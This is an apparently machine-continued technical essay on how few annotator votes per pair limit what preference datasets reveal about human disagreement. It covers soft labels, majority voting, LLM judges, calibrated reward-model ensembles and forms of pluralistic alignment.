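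Squared error avoids the problem. Even with single votes, it averages 0.21 for the correct model and 0.30 for the overconfident one, so a researcher can compare predicted splits using one vote on each of many pairs. The simulations also drew as many answers per item from each model as there were human votes, so more votes per item also meant more precise estimates of the models' responses. A reward model that outputs a probability doesn't need repeated answers.

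The number of votes can vary between pairs. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) measured how much extra votes help in three datasets where annotators label emotions in dialogue. In one, seeing another annotator's vote reduced the error in predicting a person's label by 0.583 on a logarithmic scale, and seeing one more reduced it by only 0.221. The other two datasets had the same pattern. In a related task, predicting the votes on the next turn of a dialogue, sending extra votes to the turns where they seemed likely to help most beat an even allocation in two datasets but not in the third. A team that sends extra votes to disputed pairs should record its rule for doing so, because the number of votes then depends on the annotators' answers, as it does in HelpSteer2.

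### Three ways to spend 40,000 judgments

A budget of 40,000 judgments, about the size of MultiPref, could pay for 4 votes on each of 10,000 pairs or 40 votes on each of 1,000. A mixed design could have 500 people make 80 judgments each:

- 25,000 judgments put 4 votes on each of 6,250 pairs.
- 10,000 judgments put 100 votes on each of another 100 pairs, chosen at random from the same source.
- 5,000 judgments are repeats. Each person judges ten of the 6,250 pairs again after a week or two, with the responses in the opposite order, and no two people repeat the same pair.

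The table compares the designs under the same assumptions as before. Margins of error are in percentage points.

| What the researcher wants to know | 10,000 pairs, 4 votes | 1,000 pairs, 40 votes | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot's average share of votes | ±0.7 | ±1.8 | ±0.9 |
| Average inter-annotator agreement | ±0.5 | ±1.0 | ±0.7 |
| Split on one evenly divided pair | ±49 | ±15 | ±10 on 100 pairs, ±49 on the rest |
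| Pairs wrongly sorted as contested or agreed | 26% | 10% | 6% of 100 pairs, 26% of the rest |
| Within-person share of disagreement | No estimate | No estimate | ±5 |

The design with 10,000 pairs is the best of the three for ranking chatbots and covers the widest range of prompts, which should also help in training. It measures average agreement precisely but cannot show which pairs people dispute. It also cannot always show how many pairs they dispute. For example, it could not distinguish the two earlier datasets, in which 60 and 44 percent of pairs were contested.

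With 40 votes on each of 1,000 pairs, a researcher can distinguish those datasets and describe individual pairs reasonably well. But this design covers a tenth as many prompts, so its estimates for the two averages are less precise. It also cannot measure wavering, because nobody judges the same pair twice.

The mixed design loses little precision on the averages and is the only one that measures wavering directly. The researcher can use its 100 densely labelled pairs to estimate the overall distribution of splits, then use that distribution to shrink the noisy soft labels on the other 6,250. The 100 pairs are too few to train on but would make a good test set. Repeating only these pairs, instead of spreading the repeats over 5,000, could nearly double the margin of error on the within-person share. Even the mixed design cannot divide the disagreement on a single pair into wavering and stable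 preferences, because with 50 repeats on one pair, the margin of error on that share would be over 30 points.

The margins of error also assume that the votes come from many different people. Suppose people differ in how often they prefer one chatbot's responses, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the same 40 people judged all 1,000 pairs, these differences would add a margin of error of about 3 points to the chatbot's average share, and having them judge more pairs wouldn't reduce it. The added margin would fall to 0.9 points with 500 people and 0.6 with 1,000 people, each judging 40 pairs. Recruiting more people also makes it easier to compare groups, although the suggested 20 annotators per item would be enough only for averages over many items.

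A pilot study can replace these assumptions with measurements. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, describes how to use generalizability theory to estimate the variance due to items, people and other sources, and then use those estimates to choose the numbers of items and raters. For preference data, the pilot should have annotators label items again after a delay, and the team should recruit more people than it needs because some will not return.

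### Language-model judges in place of missing votes

Language models can judge far more pairs than people can, at much lower cost. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label 1,000 items from each of ChaosNLI's three parts. They compared the fraction of models that chose each label with the fraction of 100 people who did, and calculated how many randomly drawn human votes would match the human distribution equally well:

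equivalent human votes = expected squared error of one human vote / squared error of the panel

The panel was worth about 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human votes on the three parts. The third part, where people chose between two explanations, is the closest in format to a preference pair. On a separate set of comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 models was worth only 1.5 votes.

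Adding more models would barely help, because the models tend to make the same errors. Extrapolating from the 32 models, Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than 2.4 to 4.0 human votes on ChaosNLI.

Each model gave a single label, with no randomness in its answers, so it could not express uncertainty. Training on human votes may work better. Kohli's soft-label model had an average squared error of 0.079 on the two parts of ChaosNLI with three labels. The panel study's figures for those parts suggest that one human vote has an expected error of about 0.40, so this single small model was roughly as accurate as the average of five human votes. The comparison is approximate because the items differ, and the model was trained on about 218,000 human votes.

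A panel could still supplement a few human votes. If a panel worth 3.4 votes did equally well on preferences, the best weighted average of its labels and four human votes would be about as accurate as 7.4 human votes. That would help with the 6,250 pairs in the mixed design, but it is still far short of 96 votes. A densely labelled subset would show how much weight to give the panel. The panel cannot replace the delayed repeats, because asking a model twice does not show whether a person would change their mind.

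## What training and evaluation on soft labels can learn from disagreement

Four votes give a poor estimate of how people split on one pair, but a reward model can still learn from them without bias. Suppose the model predicts that a fraction q of people will choose response A, and the soft label is p̂. The log loss is

−p̂ · log q − (1 − p̂) · log(1 − q)

which, as noted earlier, equals the average of the losses on the four separate votes. The loss is linear in p̂, so label errors that average zero do not change its expected value. Over all possible draws of four annotators, the expected loss has the same formula with p* in place of p̂, and it is lowest when q = p*.

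If a thousand similar pairs all split the population 70/30, their soft labels will range from 0 to 1, but a model that must make the same prediction for all of them will still do best by predicting about 70 percent. One vote on each of 4,000 such pairs would give the same answer. This is also true with squared error. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that it holds when training uses a single vote drawn at random from each item's votes. Individual training steps then vary more, especially on evenly split items, but the average step is the same as with the soft label.

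More pairs can therefore make up for sampling noise, but they can't remove within-person variation, which is part of p*. If everyone chooses A 70 percent of the time, a perfectly trained model predicts 70 percent, just as it would if 70 percent of people always chose A and the rest always chose B. On the earlier estimate, half to four fifths of the disagreement that such a model reproduces would come from within-person variation.

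*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same splits in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to estimate one correct label per pair and a reliability score for each annotator, rather than to preserve the disagreement. An annotator who always prefers short answers could receive a low score for having an unusual taste if most of the others prefer long ones. The paper reports better alignment from this method, but other researchers report gains from preserving the splits, so better performance alone cannot show whether the splits record disagreement or noise.

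### Where sampling noise does shift the target

The result fails when the votes are processed nonlinearly, most commonly by majority voting. On a pair split 70/30 in favour of A, A wins 78 percent of the time with four votes and ties broken at random, so a model trained on the winners learns to predict 78 percent. With 20 votes per pair, it would learn 97 percent. Extra votes make the majority label more likely to identify the favourite, but they also move the model's prediction further from the actual split.

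Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) prove in *How many labelers do you have?* that training on majority labels inflates a model's scores by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of votes per pair. With four votes, the factor is about 1.5 on pairs that are not too one-sided. Training on all the votes gives correct probabilities if the model's assumptions hold. If the assumed relation between scores and votes is wrong, training on majority labels can be better at finding the favourite, because its accuracy keeps improving as votes are added. But their theory assumes that all annotators apply the same standard and differ only in how reliably they follow it, so it does not cover differences of taste.

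Filtering out disputed pairs distorts the target even more. If a researcher keeps only pairs with four matching votes, A wins 97 percent of the 70/30 pairs that remain. In a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those pairs, the gap between the two scores is exactly four times its true size.

A model trained to predict the entropy of each soft label also learns the wrong value, because entropies calculated from few votes are too low on average. Training on more pairs does not correct this. It is better to train the model to predict the split and calculate the entropy from its prediction.

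The last problem is overfitting. A large model that sees the same pairs many times can memorise that a particular pair received four votes out of four, instead of learning what similar pairs have in common. Its predictions on the training pairs then reproduce the sampling noise.

### Hard and soft labels in practice

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested the effect of repeated training on 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by many people with one of ten categories. They simulated smaller datasets by drawing 5 to 50 labels per image, then trained a network for 200 passes through the data. One version used the soft label throughout. Another drew a new vote for each image at the start of every pass, and a third cycled through the image's votes in a fixed order. The table gives the log loss (lower is better) on new images, measured against the full set of human labels.

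| Votes per image | Soft label | New random vote each pass | Cycling through votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Single votes did better than soft labels at every size, although both have the same expected target. The differences are small and each result averages only five runs, so none is significant after Holm's correction. The soft-label loss also rises from 25 to 50 votes, when it should fall, which suggests how much the results vary by chance. With all the available labels, soft labels and random votes were practically equal, at 0.510 and 0.505, while majority labels gave 0.728.

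A second test fits the memorisation account. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each randomly drawn vote for 5, 10 or 50 passes through the data instead of one, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 respectively. A vote is easier to memorise when it stays the same for longer. Reward models usually make far fewer passes, so the effect on them may be smaller.

On all three datasets that Singh and colleagues tested, soft labels brought the model closer to the human distribution than majority labels did. They report an average reduction of 32 percent in the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but the reductions in their results are 32 percent for photographs, 13 percent for ChaosNLI and 16 percent for judgments of politeness, which average 20 percent. The politeness data have only 6.7 labels per item and five possible answers. Even a perfect model would have a divergence of about 0.3 from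 such small samples if all five answers were common, and somewhat less otherwise. The divergence on these data fell from 0.430 to 0.361, so soft labels may have removed much more than 16 percent of the avoidable error.

Results for reward models are mixed. Fang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on soft and majority labels and tested them on RewardBench, where one response is usually clearly better, and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. They measured squared error against a single recorded winner.

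| Training data and labels | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, soft | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, soft | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Training on soft labels gave better probabilities with both MultiPref and HelpSteer3, but with MultiPref it lowered RewardBench accuracy by four points. On PPE-P, only the model trained on MultiPref's soft labels had a squared error below 0.25, the error from always predicting 50 percent. The HelpSteer3 models may be overconfident because the dataset keeps the annotations that agreed best, which makes even its soft labels too one-sided.

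Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement when training a language model to be less toxic. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, and averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229. The difference is negligible, as one would expect if both methods give the model the same target. Keeping every rating did better than requiring full consensus or picking one rating at random. A random rating also gives the right target on average, so that method probably did worse because it used less data. Lower toxicity does not show that the model learned how raters disagreed.

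### Pairwise calibration

A single reward model can predict a 70/30 split, but it still gives one response the higher score. A language model trained to maximise that score will favour the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues therefore train several reward models whose disagreements are supposed to match those of the population. Each model j has a weight α_j, the weights add up to 1, and the ensemble's predicted split is the total weight of the models that score A above B:

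p̂_ens = Σ α_j · 1[r_j(A) > r_j(B)]

The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂_ens − p*)² over prompts and pairs of responses is at most ε. Developers can then train a separate language model with each reward model. They can show users several answers, let users choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights.

The number of reward models needed is of order 1/ε. To prove this, Halpern and colleagues imagine drawing k people at random and giving each a reward model that reproduces that person's preferences. The ensemble's split on any pair is then the average of k random votes, so its variance is p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one such ensemble must be as good as the average, so 1/(4ε) models are enough. An ε of 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points, takes 25 models. With eight models, there is guaranteed to be an ensemble with a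 typical error of at most about 18 points, although a good choice of models and weights may do better.

The proof shows that a good ensemble exists, but not how to find it. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt with every p* known. Another theorem allows models with extreme preferences to be removed, but its guarantee is loose. In one version, with ε = 0.01, a model counts as extreme if it disagrees with people at a rate above 40 percentage points plus three times the lowest possible rate. If even the best model disagrees with a quarter of votes, this threshold is 115%, so no model can count as extreme.

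The method also treats inconsistency within each person as stable disagreement between people. If everyone chooses A 70 percent of the time, a calibrated ensemble gives 70 percent of the weight to models that always choose A and the rest to models that always choose B. The ensemble predicts the votes correctly, but the models that always choose B don't represent any actual person.

Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one model at a time. The first model learns to predict the soft labels. They then subtract the ensemble's current prediction from each soft label, train the next model on the remainder, and adjust all the weights. Suppose three of four annotators chose A and the first model also chooses A. The ensemble predicts 1 and the soft label is 0.75, so the remainder is −0.25, which pushes the second model towards B. The remainder is the same whether the dissenting vote reflects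 a lasting preference or chance in who was asked.

### Beating the best single model on coin flips

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models on each of their four datasets. They compared the ensemble's squared error against the soft labels on new prompts with the lowest error possible for a single reward model that had to predict 0 or 100 percent. Such a model would choose the majority's favourite on every pair, with an error of (1 − m)², where m is the majority share. Ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than this single model on all four datasets, and improvement levelled off at about six models.

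A predictor can beat that benchmark without any information about human preferences. Suppose each pair gets four votes and every vote is a fair coin flip. An equally weighted average of two reward models that always disagree predicts 50 percent for every pair.

| Votes | Probability | Error of the best single model | Error of two opposed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 12.5% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 to 1 | 50% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
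| 2 to 2 | 37.5% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

The two opposed models have half the error of a single model that correctly predicts the outcome of every vote. The stagewise method would tend to produce such a pair. When the votes are coin flips, the first model's choices are arbitrary, and the remainders average −0.5 where it chose A and 0.5 where it chose B. If the order of the responses is random, the second model learns to make the opposite choices.

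The comparison can be worked out for real data as well. On a pair with majority share m, always predicting 50 percent has an error of (m − 0.5)². Subtracting (1 − m)² leaves

m − 0.75

so a constant prediction of 50 percent beats the best single model whenever the average majority share is below 75 percent. With the majority shares given earlier, and 76 percent for PersonalLLM, the constant would win by about 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2, and lose by 0.01 on PersonalLLM and 0.09 on Reddit TL;DR. The treatment of ties makes the MultiPref margin uncertain, but probably not its direction.

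On Reddit TL;DR, an ensemble needs to predict which summary people prefer, but not which pairs they disagree about. A model that always identified the summary most people preferred, and always predicted the average majority share of 84 percent for it, would beat the benchmark by 0.16², or about 0.026.

Halpern and colleagues also compared their reward models by having each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings were only loosely correlated. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, the models' top-ranked responses were all cautious but differed in tone and emphasis. The ensembles therefore contain more variety than a model and its opposite would. But reward models can differ because they fitted different noise, so the variety among them does not show that they match the variety among people.

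The absolute error is also hard to interpret because, as mentioned earlier, sampling noise in the test labels adds to it. Halpern and colleagues' formula is

expected measured error = true error + E[p*(1 − p*)] / n

The last term is the same for every model, so it does not affect their ranking. With four votes per pair, it is 0.0625 if the population is split 50–50 on every pair, and 0.042 if the population splits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Researchers can estimate the term by averaging p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) over the test pairs, where n is the number of votes per pair, and subtract it before reporting the error.

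Three further comparisons would make the evidence stronger:

- The ensemble should beat a constant prediction of 50 percent, and also a model that predicts the favourite with the same confidence on every pair.
- It should beat an ensemble trained on shuffled labels. The shuffle should exchange majority shares between pairs but leave each pair's favourite unchanged. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled whole label distributions between images, and accuracy fell to 12 percent, close to guessing. That proves only that the labels have to match the images, because the shuffle also destroyed the information about the most popular answer.
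- It should predict the votes of annotators who contributed nothing to the training data, as Kohli's soft-label model did on ChaosNLI. Otherwise it may have learned the habits of a few prolific annotators.

An ensemble that passed all three tests would have learned something about which pairs people disagree on. It could still have learned which pairs individuals judge inconsistently, so the evaluation would also need repeated judgments from the same people.

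### Whether reward models recognise contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues test more directly whether reward models can find the pairs that people dispute. They trained models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, then measured the gap between the scores given to the two responses in each of 500 new pairs per dataset. Standard models gave similar gaps whether or not annotators had disagreed. For example, a HelpSteer2 model trained to predict average ratings on a five-point scale gave a gap of 1.57 points on pairs without opposing votes, 1.22 on contested pairs, and 1.34 on pairs where annotators had strongly preferred opposite responses. Training on every vote instead of the majority made the models less confident overall, but they still didn't distinguish disputed pairs from undisputed ones well.

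Sampling noise alone could explain similar gaps on contested and unanimous pairs if every pair splits 85/15, as in the earlier dataset, because a perfect model would then be equally confident on both. But if the splits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, a perfect model would predict an average vote share for the favourite of 84 percent on unanimous pairs and 69 percent on contested ones. Similar gaps may therefore mean either that the models missed real differences in how much people disagree about each pair or that those differences were small.

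The models that Zhang and colleagues designed to predict disagreement provide some evidence that the labels record real disagreement and not only sampling noise. One model, Mean-Var, gives each response a normal distribution of scores instead of a single score. It draws a score for each of the two responses and predicts a tie if the scores differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by up to 1.5, and a strong preference if they differ by more. It treats a pair as likely to be contested if the average scores are close and the distributions are wide. Another model, for HelpSteer2, predicts how many annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5, and flags responses likely to receive both 1s and 5s.

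Zhang and colleagues measure how well a model detects contested pairs by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random contested pair a higher predicted chance of being contested than a random uncontested pair. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.438 | 0.489 |
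| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean-Var | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Rating distribution | Not tested | 0.648 |

The best new model improves on the better standard Bradley-Terry model by 0.16 on each dataset. With 500 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.05 to 0.08, depending on how many pairs count as contested. The best scores are therefore above chance, which would not happen on new pairs if the disagreement were pure sampling noise.

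Only part of the improvement comes from predicting a variance. The earlier method from Siththaranjan and colleagues also predicts one but does not use ties or the strength of preferences, and it accounts for a little over half of the gain on MultiPref. The rest comes from the other changes in Mean-Var, which include learning from ties. A standard model gives the two responses in a pair close scores both when people disagree about which is better and when they consider them equal, so it may not distinguish the two cases.

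Researchers using AI judges face a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model chose a winner in 73.8 percent of contested MultiPref pairs and 73.1 percent of pairs without opposing votes. They also used the rating-distribution model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. In 21 prompts, some responses complied with a request and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. Another 8 prompts were underspecified. People could plausibly disagree for these reasons. However, the researchers knew that the model had flagged these prompts, and they did not report how often the same features appear in the other WildBench prompts.

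### How four votes limit the score

An AUROC of 0.615 looks low, but even a perfect model could not reach 1, because the test labels come from a few votes. Let η be the probability that four votes on a pair include any dissent:

η = 1 − p*⁴ − (1 − p*)⁴

For a 70/30 pair this is 75 percent, and for a 90/10 pair it is 34 percent. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, prove a formula for the best possible AUROC when labels are random in this way:

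best AUROC = 1 − E[min{η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η)}] / [2θ(1 − θ)]

Here η and η′ belong to two randomly chosen pairs, and θ is the average of η. The expectation measures how often the votes put two pairs in the wrong order. The result depends on how the population splits are distributed.

| Population splits in the dataset | Best possible AUROC with four votes |
|---|---|
| Half unanimous, half 50/50 | 0.94 |
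| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent | 0.80 |
| Clustered towards the middle (Beta with a = b = 2) | 0.73 |
| All 85/15 | 0.50 |

In the two middle cases, a score of 0.615 is between two fifths and half of the way from guessing to the maximum. The real maximum will be somewhat different, because Zhang and colleagues' definition of a contested pair also depends on ties and the strength of preferences. A test set with 100 votes per pair would raise the maximum and show how much of the remaining gap comes from the model.

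Noisy or closely matched judgments can also explain why models seem to do worse on disputed items. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares language models' scores with human preference scores on 500 items. For one Llama model, the correlation was 0.43 on all items and 0.25 on the 60 percent that people disputed most. Part of this drop is expected even from a good model, because people's average preferences on disputed items tend to be close together, which leaves less variation to predict.

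### Separating quality from disagreement

Models such as Mean-Var are useful only if their variances have a definite meaning, but choices between two responses leave the scale of the variances open, as mentioned earlier. Suppose response A has an average score of μ_A and a standard deviation of σ_A, and likewise for B. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the predicted split is

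P(A preferred) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 0.5 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives a 69/31 split, and so does a gap of 5 with a standard deviation of 10. An even split means that the averages are equal, but is compatible with any variance. Mean-Var reduces the problem by using graded answers, because its fixed limits for a tie and a slight preference set a scale for the differences.

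The anchor method of Fang and colleagues sets the scale with the two threshold labels described earlier. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the low and high thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the probability that a response exceeds each one. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84 percent of people place a response above the lower one and 16 percent place it above the higher one. The average of their views is then 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69 and 31 percent, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, because more people hold extreme views of the response.

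This solves the mathematical problem if the labels come from people, but in the experiments they come from another reward model or from a language model acting as a judge. Fang and colleagues score each response, then set both labels by whether the score exceeds each threshold. A single score doesn't show how much people disagree, so the variance the model learns may reflect how hard the score is to predict from the text.

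After training on MultiPref, the version of the method with anchor labels from the Skywork reward model reached 82.1 percent accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 73.2 percent for a mean-and-variance model without anchors and 71.7 percent for soft-label Bradley-Terry. But the model also learns a strong existing model's judgments from the anchor labels. Fang and colleagues' baselines do not include a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same extra labels, which would be needed to separate this effect from the benefit of estimating variance. On PPE-P, a version with labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 58.2 percent, slightly below the 59.3 percent of soft-label Bradley-Terry.

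Fang and colleagues also used the variances to choose the best of several responses. When they penalised responses with a high variance, a separate reward model, UltraRM-13b, rated the chosen responses more highly. The variances therefore help to identify unreliable high scores, but ratings from another reward model cannot show whether the variances measure human disagreement. To test that, researchers would need to compare the predicted variances with the spread of many people's ratings of the same responses.

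## Whether a model should reflect the disagreement that is found

A developer who knew exactly how people split on every pair would still have to decide what a model should say to each of them. The case for training a model to reflect annotators' splits rests on four claims:

1. Soft labels estimate how the population splits.
2. Those splits reflect stable disagreement.
3. The annotators represent the people who matter.
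4. Disagreement among those people should shape what the model does.

Data can show whether soft labels are accurate and whether people stand by their answers. Deciding whose answers should count, and what a model should do when those people disagree, also takes moral judgment.

### Whether the splits are accurate and stable

Vote shares in a random sample match the population's on average, so a model trained on many pairs can learn the correct proportions even if each label is noisy. Disagreement also persisted when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected more ratings of what follows from a short text, according to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026). If nearly everyone agreed and the splits were accidents of sampling, the extra ratings should have been nearly unanimous.

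However, four votes are weak evidence about a single pair, and paid annotators are not a random sample. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis which found that the makers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. They propose using methods from survey research to define the target population, recruit by quota, and give more weight to groups that are still under-represented. This weighting reduces precision. If a group makes up 20 percent of the population but 5 percent of the annotators, each of its votes has to count for four, and 100 weighted votes carry about as much information as 68 from a balanced sample.

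The evidence that the splits are stable is weaker. Reward models can predict better than chance which new pairs people will dispute, so the disagreement depends on the responses. But the retests suggest that half to four fifths of the disagreement comes from people who would answer differently another time. These votes can still help predict how others will vote, but they are a poor reason to tell users that a split reflects groups with rival values.

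Ghafouri and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should check whether answers reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They apply this to pluralistic methods as well as majority voting, because personalising a model to someone assumes that the person has stable preferences. In their scheme, a developer excludes or downweights answers that don't reflect a preference, interprets preferences formed on the spot with caution, and uses pluralistic methods only for the rest.

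The logic is sound, since averaging or preserving a meaningless answer doesn't make it meaningful. Applying it is harder, because a single vote doesn't show which category it belongs to. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little of the variation in people's inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen out inconsistent people when recruiting. They also leave open whether filtering would improve reward models. It is easier for a developer to estimate how much of a dataset's disagreement is stable, by repeating questions, than to decide how to treat each vote.

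### Whose votes count

The choice of annotators affects the trained model. Ali and colleagues trained separate copies of seven language models on ratings from contrasting groups of participants, with equal numbers of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the copies' answers. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and copies trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

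These differences are small compared with the 0.242 reduction in toxicity from training on everyone's ratings. They also depend on a single judge, GPT-4o-mini. Conservative and Black participants had rated the same responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, so they may understand emotional awareness differently. A model trained on their ratings could seem more aware to them even if GPT-4o-mini rates it as less aware. Human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85 percent of the time, but it would be fairer to have each group score the models.

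A sample can match the population and still give too little weight to the people who know most about a question. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, warn of "perspectival homogenization", which occurs when some part of a system's development excludes or weakens relevant disagreement without justification. They specify relevant disagreement because not all disagreement improves a decision. They also distinguish belonging to a marginalised group from having the knowledge that its members may gain through experience. Recruiting by demographic quota ensures that a sample includes members of the group, but only makes it more likely that the sample includes people with that knowledge.

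A model can also predict the overall split correctly while being wrong about each group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, in which 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose response A. A model that swapped the two groups' percentages would still correctly predict the overall 50/50 split.

### From what people prefer to what a model should do

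Xu and colleagues go furthest in defending disagreement. They call variation between annotators an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) and want dataset makers to preserve it whether or not it improves performance. People now ask language models for advice on many subjects, and a dataset that reduces divided judgments to one winner trains those models on a consensus that never existed. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, add that many societies value accepting competing views for its own sake, and that meeting diverse ideas improves deliberation.

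This is persuasive as a rule for keeping data, because nobody can recover individual votes from a majority, and keeping the votes still lets anyone calculate one. It is incomplete as a rule for training, because Xu and colleagues exclude errors from the variation they want to preserve and concede that separating the two reliably remains difficult. They cite Zhang and colleagues for the claim that annotation errors explain fewer than a quarter of disputed cases, but they seem to have misread that study, which counted errors in the responses, not mistakes by annotators.

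In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object that even stable, representative preferences can be a bad guide. People say they want accurate and honest answers, but in the moment they often reward agreement and confidence. Raters without expertise take fluency and length as signs of quality. Kazeev and Phan would train models to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever raters prefer. A model could draft a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but not invent a customer's testimonial. They accept pluralism in style, local conventions, and the many trade-offs between values that respect those limits.

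Pluralists can reply that they accept limits too. Sorensen and colleagues allow a developer to rule out answers on grounds such as safety, however many people support them. The two sides differ more over where the limits lie and who sets them, and Kazeev and Phan discuss the charge that their own limits reflect a particular culture. Their objection is decisive against using votes to settle a medical fact or to decide whether to help someone sabotage a reactor, but it gives no reason to impose one taste in gift advice or nonsense verse.

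### Presenting views, adapting to a perspective, or matching a population

Even when disagreement should matter, a model can respond to it in different ways. Sorensen and colleagues define three:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the full range of reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that a society considers acceptable.
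- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from a stated perspective, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate three kinds of pluralistic model with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50 percent of residents want a broad expansion, 30 percent want one with exemptions, and 20 percent want to keep the current access for cars. An Overton-pluralistic model would describe all three positions. A steerable one, told to put people with limited mobility first, would reason from that priority. A distributional one would give the three answers 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time.

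Each aim calls for its own evidence. For Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures:

coverage = views that both the model and people express / views that people express

validity = views that both the model and people express / views that the model expresses

A model that described the two kinds of expansion and added a position nobody holds would score two thirds on both. To test steering towards a group, they compare two distances from the group's own answers:

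gain = distance of the model's default answers − distance of its steered answers

A positive gain shows that steering brought the model closer to the group. Without that comparison, a model that merely acted out a stereotype could look responsive. Distributional pluralism requires comparing whole distributions. One measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and people's. If people split 70, 20 and 10 percent over three answers and the model splits 70, 30 and 0, the total variation is only 0.1, yet the model never gives an answer that one person in ten would choose.

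Only distributional pluralism depends directly on accurate proportions. If the residents actually split 40, 35 and 25 percent, the Overton and steered answers about car-free streets would stay the same, but the distributional target would change. Overton pluralism mainly needs enough respondents for each view to come up. If a fifth of the population holds a view, four respondents have a 41 percent chance of missing it, and 20 have about a 1 percent chance. Proportions matter for Overton pluralism only if a view needs a minimum level of support. They matter for steering when the stated perspective belongs to a group whose members disagree.

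Noisy soft labels therefore most harm methods such as Halpern and colleagues' pairwise calibration, which Wu and Bodhwani class as distributional. Of the 38 classifications of published work in their review, 18 are distributional pluralism, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), one of the few Overton projects, trains one small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined the outputs of several models.

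Matching a population makes most sense when the purpose is to simulate one, for instance to pilot a survey. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a general chatbot has no obvious target population, and that a matching model would repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. They found that standard alignment training usually moves models away from the distribution of human answers. Gemma's distance from Americans' answers to opinion questions, for example, rose from 0.36 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Part of that increase may only mean that the original model was less decisive, because even a model that spread its answers evenly over the options would be closer to a divided public than one that always gave the same answer.

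### People who choose differently may accept the same answers

A forced choice between two responses can make people look more opposed than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians mark chatbot responses as acceptable or not and explain why. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses, which three people judged as a set. In 225 of the 321 judgments, or 70 percent, the person accepted more than one response. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

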